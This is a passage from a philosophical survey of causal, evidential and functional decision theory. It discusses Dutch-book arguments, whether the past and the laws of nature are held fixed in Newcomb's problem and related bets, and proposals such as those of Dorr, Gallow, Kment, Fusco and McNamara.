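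Another repair lets the buyer consider several probability distributions over the contents and judge each box by the distribution that is worst for it. He then treats each box as probably empty and buys neither, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon argues that a causal theorist who dislikes risk can choose a safe option in unstable cases like these. In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes another case in which CDT seems to lead to exploitation and long-run poverty. He urges caution, and thinks causal theorists can avoid the trouble with a better account of when one decision is part of a larger one. None of these proposals requires the buyer to give up the counterfactual that the contents would be the same whichever box he bought.

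### Causal theorists who do not lose, or do not mind losing

Schwarz examines Psycho Insurance, an alleged Dutch book from Ahmed. An agent may press a button or not. Pressing costs her $1 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would press, and earns her $1 if it predicted that she wouldn't. Not pressing pays nothing. Before she learns the result, she may bet that the prediction was right, which earns her 50 cents if it was and costs her $1.50 if it wasn't. If she presses and bets, she loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was.

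Ahmed argues that CDT can lead her to do this. If she thinks the predictor probably expected her to press, pressing looks better. Schwarz replies that she may not keep this credence as she deliberates, and that she can also settle on not pressing. She is then confident that the predictor foresaw this, and expects to gain 50 cents from the bet. If she were to press instead, she would get $1 from the button but lose $1.50 on the bet. So her decision is stable, and it is the best of three stable states. The others are pressing, worth −50 cents, and perfect indecision, worth nothing. Schwarz is inclined to think that CDT should require the best stable state, in which case she never loses.

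He adds that pressing may not be stable. It is stable only if, had she not pressed, she would still have thought the prediction was right, placed the bet and lost $1.50. But perhaps she would have kept her actual opinion that the predictor expected her to press. She would then have declined the bet and broken even, which is better than losing 50 cents. So whether this Dutch book works depends on another counterfactual that the problem doesn't state, about what the agent would have believed.

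Choosing the best stable state would not help in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, where no definite purchase or refusal is stable. But Schwarz has also defended causal theorists who do lose. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008) he describes a game for an agent and her clone, each of whom has a box. Both boxes contain $60 if a fair coin landed heads, and both are empty if it landed tails. An agent who opens her box keeps the $60 or pays $40 if it is empty. She must pay another $40 if her clone opens an empty box. Beforehand she can also pay $65 for a bet that returns $140 if the boxes are empty. (Schwarz's first statement of the bet has it pay when there is money in the box, but his figures require the opposite.)

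A causal decision theorist buys the bet and opens the box, because opening is better by $10 on average whatever her clone does. Her clone reasons the same way. She ends up with 60 − 65 = −$5 after heads and −80 + 140 − 65 = −$5 after tails. Two evidential decision theorists would leave their boxes closed and gain $5 each on average.

Schwarz thinks the causal agent has made no mistake. Since her clone opens the other box, she would have had an expected loss of $15 if she had left her own box closed. She was unlucky in her partner, and an evidential decision theorist paired with a clone who opens would have done worse. This is a good answer for the clone game, at least for anyone who already holds the clone's act fixed, but it helps less against the other arguments. The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday could have refused every offer and lost nothing, whatever the seller had predicted. So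 could the agent that bought B for $1 and sold it for 50 cents.

### When evidential theorists come off worse

Causal theorists can find cases in which their opponents do badly. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game between Chooser and Demon. Before the game, Demon predicts, almost perfectly, what Chooser will say after heads and after tails. Chooser then sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon doesn't see the coin, but he hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs are as follows.

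| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Demon wants to guess correctly. If the announcement surprises him or gives him no information, he tosses a coin of his own.

After heads, everybody says Up. After tails, an evidential decision theorist expects 44 if she says Down and Demon foresaw it, and 34 (the average of 40 and 28) if she says Up and Demon foresaw that. She says Down, so her announcements reveal how the coin landed. She wins 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

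Causal theories differ on this case. Gallow's version adds up Chooser's prospects under both predictions, which gives 34 + 40 = 74 for Up and 22 + 44 = 66 for Down, so a Chooser who follows it always says Up. Demon then learns nothing and guesses at random, and Chooser averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

EDT and CDT disagree only about what to say after tails, but the causal player is ahead only because of the 400, which she can win only after heads. If the 400 were less than 60, the evidential player would come out ahead, although neither player would have any reason to act differently. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot appeal to the greater wealth of one-boxers, but he does not conclude that EDT is false.

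Ian Wells earlier described a case in which evidential decision theorists pay to limit their own options before a later choice. Ahmed objected that the comparison is unfair because evidential and causal decision theorists know different things about what they will later do. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. In his own game, both players have the same beliefs after tails.

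His evidential player wins less than she might have, but she never loses, so her case is not equivalent to paying 20 cents for nothing. Conitzer (2015) gives a closer equivalent in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Sleeping Beauty is a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot tell which waking she is in. Conitzer constructs a variant in which a bookie can make a sure profit from evidential decision theorists. It requires that what she does at one waking is evidence about what she does at others where her information is different but symmetric. Demski's claim in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that only CDT is open to a Dutch book "in this way" may still be true, but EDT is open to Dutch books too. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions used to show that CDT and EDT are inconsistent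 over time would show the same of every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

### What a sure loss establishes

A sure loss does not show that the stated counterfactual is false. In the $10 game, the bookie sells B for $1 and buys it back for 50 cents, so he profits whatever is in the big box and whatever would have been in it. The agent loses 50 cents even if the physical hypothesis is true and it would have found $11 by taking both boxes. In matching pennies, the counterfactual was wrong because it contradicted the way the opponent moves, but the bookie's profit here gives no information about how the predictor works.

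It is harder to say whether the loss shows that the agent's beliefs conflict. The woman with the rain tickets holds two credences at once that cannot both be reasonable. The agent in the $10 game, however, has credence 1/2 that it will take one box and is certain that the prediction matches its choice, and those credences obey the rules of probability. A reader of Demski's argument objected that CDT is a rule for choosing, so an agent can use the $5 figure to rank its options without believing it as a forecast. But on Eisenstat's subjective view, counterfactual expectations are a kind of belief, and Demski can fairly ask why they should set a different price for the same bet.

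*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) constructs another Dutch book from Sleeping Beauty and attributes it to CDT letting outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible affect its choice. The same diagnosis fits here. The $5 is an average of $10 and $0, but the agent is certain that it will not take one box and find nothing. A causal theorist would not consider this a fault, because comparing an act with one not taken requires considering things that will not happen.

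Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under any interpretation of the claims involved. Buying a bet for $1 and selling the same bet for 50 cents loses under any interpretation. But the agent never thinks both trades are good at the same time. Before the choice it thinks 50 cents is too little for B, and during the choice it thinks $1 was too much. A married couple who share a bank account but disagree about the weather could lose money in the same way if she buys tickets at 60 cents and he sells them at 40, even if each of them has coherent beliefs.

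The sure loss does show that the agent's preferences change between the sale and the buy-back even though its evidence does not. This is a defect in an agent that can foresee the change, because it will pay to protect itself from its own later choice. The agent could remove the defect by making its counterfactual expectations match its conditional ones, or by keeping its counterfactuals and sticking to a plan, as in the first repair to the two-box offer. The Dutch book is therefore a reason to override the stated counterfactual only for someone who already thinks an agent should value a bet the same way before and during a choice.

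Demski thinks his constraint would bind functional decision theorists as well as causal ones. The constraint is that an act's counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree wherever the agent gives the act some credence. Suppose a Newcomb predictor is good but knows less than the agent does about what the agent will choose. Learning its own act then tells the agent almost nothing new about the prediction, so taking both boxes has the higher conditional expectation. If the agent still values one-boxing as though the prediction would follow its choice, its two expectations differ, and the bookie can sell it a bet that exploits the difference.

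## The fixed past in Newcomb's problem and under deterministic laws

The two-boxer's main premise is that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both would bring $1,000 more than taking one. A Dutch book cannot refute this premise. We are told only that the boxes were filled before the agent chose and that the choice has no effect on their contents. The reader infers the $1,000 difference by also assuming that earlier events an act does not cause would have been the same had the agent acted differently. Nearly every argument for taking both boxes uses this assumption, the fixed-past premise.

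### The case for holding the contents fixed

Lewis supported the premise with a general account of counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we consider a world that matches ours until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" (a local violation of our laws) causes the different act. Events then follow our laws again. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor filled the box long before the miracle, so the box's contents are the same in both worlds. Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT usually relies on this account.

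McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* repeats an example of Frank Jackson's that suggests why a deliberating agent should read "would" this way. Fred stands at the edge of a roof with no net below. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Each remark can be true in its own context, but Fred shouldn't act on the second, because he could talk himself into jumping by reasoning that a careful man like him would jump only above a net.

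### Horgan's case for backtracking

Terence Horgan defended the backtracking reading in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981). Suppose the agent is about to take one box and asks what would happen if she took both. On Lewis's reading, she probably imagines a world in which the predictor made a mistake, though she is 99% confident that it made none. On the backtracking reading, she imagines the predictor being right whichever act she chooses. She then compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and these are the results she would confidently expect if she learned that she had chosen those acts. Horgan argued that this makes the backtracking reading the better guide to her choice.

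The case of Fred does not refute Horgan. Fred can see that there is no net, so he knows that he won't land in one whatever he does. The agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into the opaque box, so for all she knows it could be full or empty.

Two-boxers can reply with the argument about the friend who helped to prepare the boxes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives a version that goes back to Nozick, in which the better-informed adviser is the agent herself after she has looked into the opaque box. One-boxers answer that an agent who has seen the contents is in Fred's position and can no longer learn anything about the box from her choice. Horgan himself later called the dispute a stalemate, which seems right as far as these arguments go, because each side defends its reading with a comparison that the other has already rejected.

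### Independent and contingent free choice

The two sides may also disagree about what makes the agent free to take either option. Her choice is independently free if she could take either option with everything before the choice exactly the same. It is contingently free if choosing differently would require something earlier to have been different, such as her character or the state of her brain.

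If the agent's choice is independently free, the fixed-past premise is easy to accept, since nothing earlier would have to be different for her to act otherwise. The predictor has a good record, but she could make this prediction wrong. McNamara reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that in a genuine Newcomb problem, the agent must believe she has this power, even if she is certain she won't use it.

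If her choice is only contingently free, a different act requires a different past, and the difference might be in whatever the predictor examined. Suppose the predictor judged her character yesterday, and she would take both boxes only if she had a greedier character. Then the predictor would have seen a greedier person and left the box empty. But the difference could have arisen this morning, after the prediction, or have been too small for the predictor to notice. In either case, the contents would be the same. So Horgan's counterfactual could be true if her choice is contingently free, but contingent freedom alone doesn't establish that it is.

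Kment states the condition for independent freedom exactly, although he does not use the term. An act meets it if it is compatible with all the facts that the agent's decision does not causally affect, taken together, including the laws of nature. Without backward causation, those facts include the whole past, so two different acts can both meet the condition only if the laws leave her choice open. Kment does not say whether freedom requires this, and McNamara assumes that an agent who believes in deterministic laws can still regard herself as free. An author who writes only that the agent "may choose either" has not said which kind of freedom she has, and so has not settled what would have been in the box.

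### Whether context leaves a fact to state

If the meaning of "would" changes with context, a problem's author may seem to have no fact to report. The meaning also varies in ways other than between ordinary and backtracking readings. McNamara uses an example that Lewis attributed to Quine. If Caesar had fought in Korea, it sounds true in a discussion of modern weapons that he would have used nuclear weapons, and in a discussion of his own methods that he would have used catapults. Neither claim seems to backtrack, and we can't decide between them by holding the past fixed.

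McNamara explains such cases with the idea of a salient question. The context makes some question important, and its answer must be the same in the imagined world as in the actual one. Suppose the agent took one box and found the million. If the salient question is how much the opaque box contains, she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. If it is whether the predictor was right, she would have had $1,000.

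A counterfactual is still true or false once its context is clear, and an author can make the context clear, for instance by using the contents of the opaque box as the columns of a payoff table. A reader who then insists that the agent would have had $1,000 if she had taken both boxes is using a different reading of the counterfactual. But an author cannot stipulate that the agent should be guided by the reading that holds the contents fixed, any more than she can stipulate that two-boxing is rational.

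### A bet on the past

Causal decision theorists want the reading that holds the past fixed, so they might be content with this. But Ahmed's examples show that the reading can lead them to choices many of them would rather not make.

The examples involve deterministic laws, meaning that any two possible worlds that obey them are either alike at every time or alike at none. Under deterministic laws, if someone had acted differently, either the past would have been different at every moment or something would have broken one of those laws.

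Let L be a deterministic theory of the laws, and suppose the agent is almost certain that L is true. Let H be a statement about the state of the universe at some time in the distant past. She knows that if H and L are both true, they determine that she will keep her hand down, and that if H is false and L is true, she will raise it. She doesn't know whether H is true. With McNamara's payoffs, and with the hand-raising from Kment's version, she faces this choice:

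| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Hand down | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Hand up | wins $10 | loses $1 |

She cannot affect the distant past, so a causal decision theorist gives H the same credence, p, under both acts.

E(U | do(hand down)) = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = $11p − $10

E(U | do(hand up)) = p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = $11p − $1

Raising her hand is better by $9 whatever p is. But if L is true, everyone who raises a hand loses $1 and everyone who keeps it down wins $1. Kment compares raising her hand to betting that she won't take that very bet.

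Adam Elga, a causal decision theorist, argued in 2022 that the case for raising her hand is as good as the case for taking both boxes. In both problems, one act has the higher payoff in each column, and the agent can't influence which column is true. Some causal theorists therefore accept the loss. They can point out that the agent who raised her hand would have lost $10 by keeping it down, given that H was false. They give the same answer to the two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty. But the answer requires the agent who raised her hand to take seriously a combination of act and past that the laws rule out, while an ordinary two-boxer only has to imagine a mistake that the predictor makes once in a hundred times.

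### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other example, the agent has to bet on L itself. She is again almost certain that L is true and knows that she cannot affect whether it is.

| | L true | L false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on L | $1 | $0 |
| Bet against L | $0 | $1 |

If her credence in L is 0.99, betting on L seems to be worth 99 cents and betting against it 1 cent. This calculation assumes that the truth of L doesn't depend on which bet she takes, but on Lewis's account it does. Suppose L is true and she bets on it. If she had bet against it with the same past, one of the laws in L would have been broken, so L would have been false and she would have won. Now suppose L is true and she bets against it. If she had bet on it, L would have been false for the same reason, and she would still have won nothing.

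Let r be her credence that she will bet on L. Assume that which bet she takes is independent of whether L is true, and that if L is in fact false, it would be false whichever bet she took.

E(U | do(bet on L)) = 0.99r × $1

E(U | do(bet against L)) = 0.99r × $1 + 0.01 × $1

So betting against L is better by 1 cent, although she is 99% sure that L is true. Hardly anyone defends this advice. In the bet on the past, the causal theorist ran into difficulty by comparing the two acts within each column, which is the natural way to read the table. He has difficulty with the bet on the laws because his account of counterfactuals rules out that comparison. Always accepting the counterfactuals in a payoff table therefore does badly in the bet on the past, and Lewis's account does badly in both bets.

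### Elga's proof

Elga also proved that we cannot solve the problem just by finding a better way to suppose that an agent acts. Fusco sets out the proof in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. The agent faces two problems, and in each she can raise her hand or keep it down. In the first, she bets on L by keeping it down and against L by raising it. In the second, she gets a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus for raising her hand whether or not H is true. The second problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the bonus in place of the visible $1,000.

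Write P_down for her credences on the supposition that she keeps her hand down, and P_up for her credences on the supposition that she raises it. If she is to bet on L in the first problem, she needs

P_down(L) > P_up(not L)

To take the bonus in the second problem no matter how small it is, she must not think that raising her hand makes the prize less likely.

P_up(H) ≥ P_down(H)

But L allows her to keep her hand down only if H is true, so P_down(H) is at least as high as P_down(L). And L forbids her to raise her hand if H is true, so P_up(not L) is at least as high as P_up(H). Putting these together gives

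P_up(not L) ≥ P_up(H) ≥ P_down(H) ≥ P_down(L)

which contradicts the first requirement. An agent who bets sensibly on the laws must therefore refuse a small enough bonus in the second problem. The proof assumes that she brings the same credences to both problems and that she never supposes a combination of act, past and laws that is impossible.

### What the repairs hold fixed

The main attempts to repair CDT change what the agent holds fixed when she imagines acting differently. They come from Cian Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, and work by Kment, Fusco and McNamara. The table applies each of them, and Lewis's account, to the original versions of the problems. Where a philosopher does not discuss a problem in that form, the entry gives what the account implies.

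| Account | What stays fixed | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The past, until just before the act | Hand up | Against L | Both boxes |
| Dorr | The laws and the large-scale past | Hand down | On L | Both boxes |
| Gallow | Each fact the act does not influence, taken separately | Hand up | On L | Both boxes |
| Kment | All facts the decision does not affect, taken together | Hand down | On L, in some versions | Depends on whether she thinks such facts determine her act |
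| Fusco | Not specified | Hand up | On L | Both boxes |
| McNamara | The answer to the question that the problem raises | Hand down | On L | Both boxes |

**Dorr** keeps the laws and changes the past. If the agent had raised her hand, the universe would have been slightly different at a microscopic level all the way back, while large-scale history would have been nearly the same. H would then have been false and she would have lost $1, so she keeps her hand down. L would have been true whichever bet she took, so she bets on it. The money in Newcomb's opaque box belongs to large-scale history, so it stays where it is and she takes both boxes. (A predictor who calculated from the exact microscopic state of the universe would be harder to handle, because a different state would have led to a different calculation.)

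An example of Dorr's shows the appeal of holding the laws fixed. Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law, and he is debating Nancy, who thinks it has exceptions. Lewis's account has the absurd-sounding implication that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception and Frank's whole career would have rested on a mistake.

The drawback is that the initial state of the universe depends counterfactually on whether she raises her hand, and a bookie can offer bets on that state too. Gallow describes an agent who is certain that the initial conditions were c. One bet pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise, and another pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. She should obviously take the first. But on Dorr's account, if she takes it, she has to think that if she had taken the second, the initial conditions would have been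 different and she would have won $11. If she takes the second, she has to think that the first would have paid nothing. So according to CDT, she should take the bet that she knows will pay only $1. Dorr doubts that our judgements about such outlandish situations are reliable.

Kment gets a further case by rewording the bet on the past. The payoffs are the same, but the agent now bets on whether the laws and yesterday's actual state of the universe together determine that she keeps her hand down. Suppose they do. Dorr says that if she had raised her hand, yesterday's state would have been different. But the bet is about the actual state, which together with the same laws would still imply that she keeps her hand down, so she would have won $10 by raising it. The same reasoning applies if she is going to raise her hand. CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals therefore recommends raising it, even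 though doing so always loses $1.

**Gallow** wants to keep both the laws and the past. He presents the difficulty, following Dorr, as a conflict among four plausible claims about an agent who acts in a deterministic world. If she had acted differently:

1. No law would have failed.
2. The initial conditions would have been the same.
3. Something that is in fact true would have been false.
4. Anything guaranteed by a combination of things that would have been true would also have been true.

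Together, the first, second, and fourth claims imply that everything would have been exactly as it is, which contradicts the third. Lewis gives up the first claim, Dorr the second, and Gallow the fourth.

On Gallow's theory, a counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it, and a model may include only variables that can vary independently of one another. A model may include the agent's act and whether a law fails. To see whether the act influences the laws, Gallow looks at nearby possible worlds, including some where she does the same thing in a slightly different way. On Lewis's account of which worlds are nearby, some of these contain a miracle and the actual world does not, although her act is the same in all of them. So her act doesn't determine whether a law fails. On Dorr's account, no nearby world contains a miracle, whatever she does, so again her act makes no difference.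 Similar arguments show that her act does not influence the initial conditions. But no correct model can include the act, the laws and the initial conditions together, because the laws and initial conditions determine the act. So no correct model supports the conclusion that she could not have acted differently.

This gives the right answer in the bet on the laws, and also in Gallow's bet on initial conditions that the agent already knows. It gives no answer if she bets on the conjunction, that the initial conditions were c and no law fails. Gallow doesn't think this is a defect, because he thinks it is unclear whether the conjunction is outside her control. Two facts can each be outside someone's control even though their conjunction is not. Suppose she has left a coin untossed. The fact that it doesn't land heads is outside her control, because she can't make a coin land heads. The same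 is true of the fact that it doesn't land tails. But the fact that it lands neither heads nor tails is within her control, because she could have made it false by tossing the coin.

The bet with the raised hand is a more serious difficulty for Gallow's rule. The agent doesn't know whether H is true, and her act does not influence it, so the rule gives H the same credence under both acts. Raising her hand therefore comes out $9 better, as it did for Lewis. Gallow's version of the bet on the past avoids this result because the agent in it already knows the initial conditions.

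**Kment** also holds fixed what the agent's decision does not affect, but he takes those facts together. In the bet on the past, the agent is certain that the laws and the past allow her to raise her hand only if H is false. She holds this connection fixed when she imagines raising her hand, so she expects to lose $1 if she raises it, and keeps it down. More generally, Kment evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. The agent should follow EDT on the supposition that those facts determine her act, and CDT on the supposition that they don't. Her overall valuation averages the two resulting valuations, weighted according to how likely she thinks each supposition is.

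This is a natural way to combine independent and contingent freedom, but it has a price in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable on either supposition, and the evidential valuation gets the same weight, w, for both acts. The evidential valuation favours one box by $979,000, and the causal valuation favours both boxes by $1,000. One-boxing is then better whenever

w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000

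which holds if w is above about 0.001. Kment accepts that he disagrees with ordinary CDT about some Newcomb problems, and he rejects the general principle that an agent should choose an act that is better in every state. On these figures, even a slight suspicion that the past determines her choice is enough to make the agent take one box.

Kment's account also has to distinguish between facts that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Under deterministic laws, the conjunction of the laws and yesterday's state of the universe implies the conjunction of the laws and tomorrow's state, and vice versa. Yet Kment has to say that the agent's decision does not affect the first conjunction but may affect the second.

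Fusco challenges Elga's assumption that the agent brings the same credences to both problems. The prizes can change what an agent expects to do, which changes her credences about what was predicted. Suppose a reliable predictor left either $10 in Hoboken, after predicting that the agent would stay there, or $15 in Secaucus, after predicting that she would go there. An agent who is 75% confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75. Once she is more than 40% confident of going, Secaucus looks better. Either choice will look right to her once she has settled on it. Fusco allows her to settle on either, while Brian Skyrms's earlier theory would keep her in Hoboken because leaving looks worse at first.

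Fusco argues that an agent can likewise settle on betting on L in Elga's first problem and on taking the bonus in the second. She will then have different credences in the two problems, so the proof does not apply. If she faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up and she has to weigh the bet against the bonus. With a bonus of $1,000, she can settle on the bet on the laws if it is worth $2,000, but she takes the bonus if the bet is worth only $100.

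The change of credences does not seem to be enough, however. Elga's problem stipulates that the agent has no influence over H. Fusco accepts that an agent who is certain of this has the same credence in H whichever act she supposes, so P_up(H) = P_down(H). Whatever her credences have become, it follows that

P_up(not L) ≥ P_up(H) = P_down(H) ≥ P_down(L)

Betting against L is then at least as good as betting on it, within the first problem alone. To make betting on L strictly better, Fusco's agent has to stop holding H fixed when she considers that bet, and hold it fixed again when she considers the bonus. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. She thinks her theory can give advice without answering this question, but in this case the advice seems to depend on the answer.

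She sees her view as close to a reply by Joyce. Joyce says that if L is true, one of the agent's acts is impossible and the agent has no real decision to make, so the agent may ignore the columns in which L is true. This saves CDT from contradiction, but an agent who is almost certain of L would then have to decide based on the cases she thinks least likely.

**McNamara** lets the problem determine what to hold fixed. The agent holds fixed the answer to the question the problem raises, provided that her act doesn't affect the answer and that each possible answer is compatible with each act. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so she takes both boxes. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether L is true, so she bets on L.

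The bet on the past raises two questions. One is whether H is true, which gives the original table. The other comes from a second table that describes the same bets equally well:

| | L true | L false, H true | L false, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand down | wins $1 | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Hand up | loses $1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |

Raising her hand does not have the higher payoff in every column of this table. She can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, because together they would settle her act. McNamara merges the two questions into the most detailed question that is coarser than both, which here is a trivial question with only one answer. Nothing stays fixed, so on his theory her credence in each counterfactual equals the corresponding conditional probability. Keeping her hand down is worth about $1 and raising it about −$1, as in EDT.

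The difficulty is in saying which questions a problem raises. Zach Barnett asked McNamara why "Was the predictor right?" is not a salient question in Newcomb's problem, since holding its answer fixed would favour one-boxing. McNamara replies that holding it fixed would make the counterfactuals backtrack. He adds that the predictor's accuracy is plausibly not independent of the act, because the agent can make the prediction wrong.

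This reply works less well if the predictor calculated the agent's choice from L and a complete description of the past. We can then draw a table for Newcomb's problem with the same three kinds of column:

| | L true | L false, box full | L false, box empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent has no influence over whether L is true, every column is compatible with both acts, and each entry is a definite payoff. The table therefore passes McNamara's tests just as well as the second table for the bet on the past does. If the two questions merge here too, nothing stays fixed and his theory recommends taking one box. He could answer that the usual story of Newcomb's problem does not mention the laws and so doesn't raise the question. But then two agents who are almost certain of L and know how the predictor works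 could get different advice because only one of their stories mentions the laws.

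## Re-reading a problem by changing what the act is taken to determine

Anyone who rejects the claim that the opaque box would hold the same sum whatever the agent did needs another account of what it would hold. The usual approach is to keep everything the author said about the mechanism and ask what the predictor responded to. Since the prediction came before the act, it must have been something the predictor could study beforehand, such as the agent's character, her program or the way she reasons. The reader then supposes that this had been different and works out both the act and the prediction from it.

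### Moving the intervention in Newcomb's problem

In the graph of Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist sets the decision D and leaves the prediction P unchanged. A functional decision theorist adds a node F for the output of the agent's decision procedure. One arrow runs from F to D, because the agent acts on the conclusion she reaches. Another runs from F to P, because the predictor worked out what someone reasoning like her would conclude. The functional decision theorist sets F and recalculates everything downstream, including P.

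If the predictor's model of the agent matches the agent's output 99% of the time, E(U | do(F = one box)) is $990,000 and E(U | do(F = both boxes)) is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures by conditioning on the act.

Only the claim about what would have happened has changed. The predictor still acts first and still makes one mistake in a hundred, and taking the second box still doesn't affect the money in the first.

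The arrow from F to P represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, in which two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on that function. It is not an ordinary causal arrow, because the agent reaches her conclusion after the predictor has left. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both show 7336. Neither affects the other, but a person who sees one display can be almost sure of the other, though a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. The predictor's model of the agent, which may be a simulation or just some notes on paper, plays the part of the second calculator.

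### Too few correlations and too many

Functional decision theorists say that CDT's hypotheticals preserve too few correlations and EDT's preserve too many. In their view, CDT fails to account for the predictor's skill because it changes the agent's act while holding the prediction of that act fixed, whereas EDT keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world, whatever its cause. The smoking lesion is the standard example of this second fault, but a version of Newcomb's problem shows it too.

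Neal describes a predictor who knows nothing about how any individual reasons and relies on statistics about groups. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each category, he is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can make both rates 77% by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

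A participant who knew her category and these rates would learn nothing about the prediction from her own act, so under EDT she should take both boxes. But the categories might depend on brain volume or gene variants, in which case she wouldn't know which one she was in. Neal shows that if she also has no other reason to think she is unusual, she should be 77% confident that the prediction matches her act, whichever act she chooses.

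E(U | one box) = 0.77 × $1,000,000 = $770,000

E(U | both boxes) = 0.23 × $1,001,000 + 0.77 × $1,000 = $231,000

EDT therefore recommends one box. But if her reasoning had come out differently, her brain would have been the same size and the predictor would have put her in the same category. In the graph, arrows run from the category to F and to P, but none runs from F to P. Setting F cuts the arrow from the category to F and leaves the prediction unchanged. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more, so on this reading FDT agrees with CDT.

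Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two kinds of predictor, without mentioning functions, by asking whether a causal decision theorist would sign, before the prediction, a binding promise to take one box. She will sign if the predictor is going to model her, because the promise changes what the predictor will find, but she has no reason to sign if it is only going to measure her brain. The test doesn't settle what she should do after the prediction, since causal decision theorists who would have signed beforehand still take both boxes if they never signed.

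### Twins and strangers in the prisoner's dilemma

The second standard case for moving the intervention is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. They choose in separate rooms, and each knows that the other reasons the same way from the same considerations. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
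| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor. A causal decision theorist defects because she can't influence her twin, and defecting gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, and they get $1,000 each. A functional decision theorist asks what the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. If it favours cooperating, both get $1,000,000, so she cooperates. An evidential decision theorist also cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too.

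Neal's version of the dilemma has the same payoffs but no twins. Alice and Sue are embezzling from their employer, and each has authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. Each then learns that she can change it to $1,000 for herself. They know little about each other's reasoning, but they are the same sort of person. If Alice cooperates by leaving the payment alone, that is some evidence that people like her cooperate, and hence that Sue will. Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if doing so raises her credence that Sue cooperates by more than 0.0005 and defecting lowers it by more than 0.0005. Neal calculates that this condition holds as long as her prior knowledge of such people is equivalent to fewer than about 1,000 observed cases, split evenly between cooperation and defection.

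Neal thinks Alice should defect. Sue's choice is as much evidence about any other embezzler of her type as it is about Alice, so it isn't a prediction of Alice in particular. If the embezzlers in one population pair up at random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defect. Cooperators do better on average only if some groups contain more of them than others and people pair up within their own group, and Alice can't choose her group.

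A functional decision theorist can accept much of this. Her decision depends on the chance, s, that Sue's choice would follow Alice's if Alice's procedure had a different output. Cooperating gains an expected s × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is the better choice whenever s is above 0.001. For the twins, s is close to 1. If Alice and Sue are alike only in education and background, s may be zero, in which case Alice should defect under FDT even though her choice is evidence about Sue's.

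### Changing the rule, the person or the program

If the node F is the output of a fixed mathematical function that in fact returns "one box", then setting F to "both boxes" means supposing something mathematically impossible, as if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. We have no agreed way to say what else would be true in that case. Several proposals avoid this problem by changing something about the agent instead of the mathematics.

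MacDermott and colleagues do this with mechanised causal graphs, which pair each ordinary variable with a second variable representing the mechanism that determines it. For the decision, this second variable is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the decision and another from the rule to the prediction. The second arrow can be an ordinary causal arrow, since the agent had her rule before the predictor examined her. EDT conditions on the decision, CDT intervenes on the decision, and FDT intervenes on the rule. All three theories can use the same graph, which makes their disagreement easy to locate.

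Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* extends the change to the time before the act, so that a different decision comes with a different past self for the predictor to examine. Taylor applies the same idea to machines and calls it policy-dependent source code. A program that outputs "one box" could not have output anything else, but the machine could have been running a different program, and a predictor who read the code would have read that program instead.

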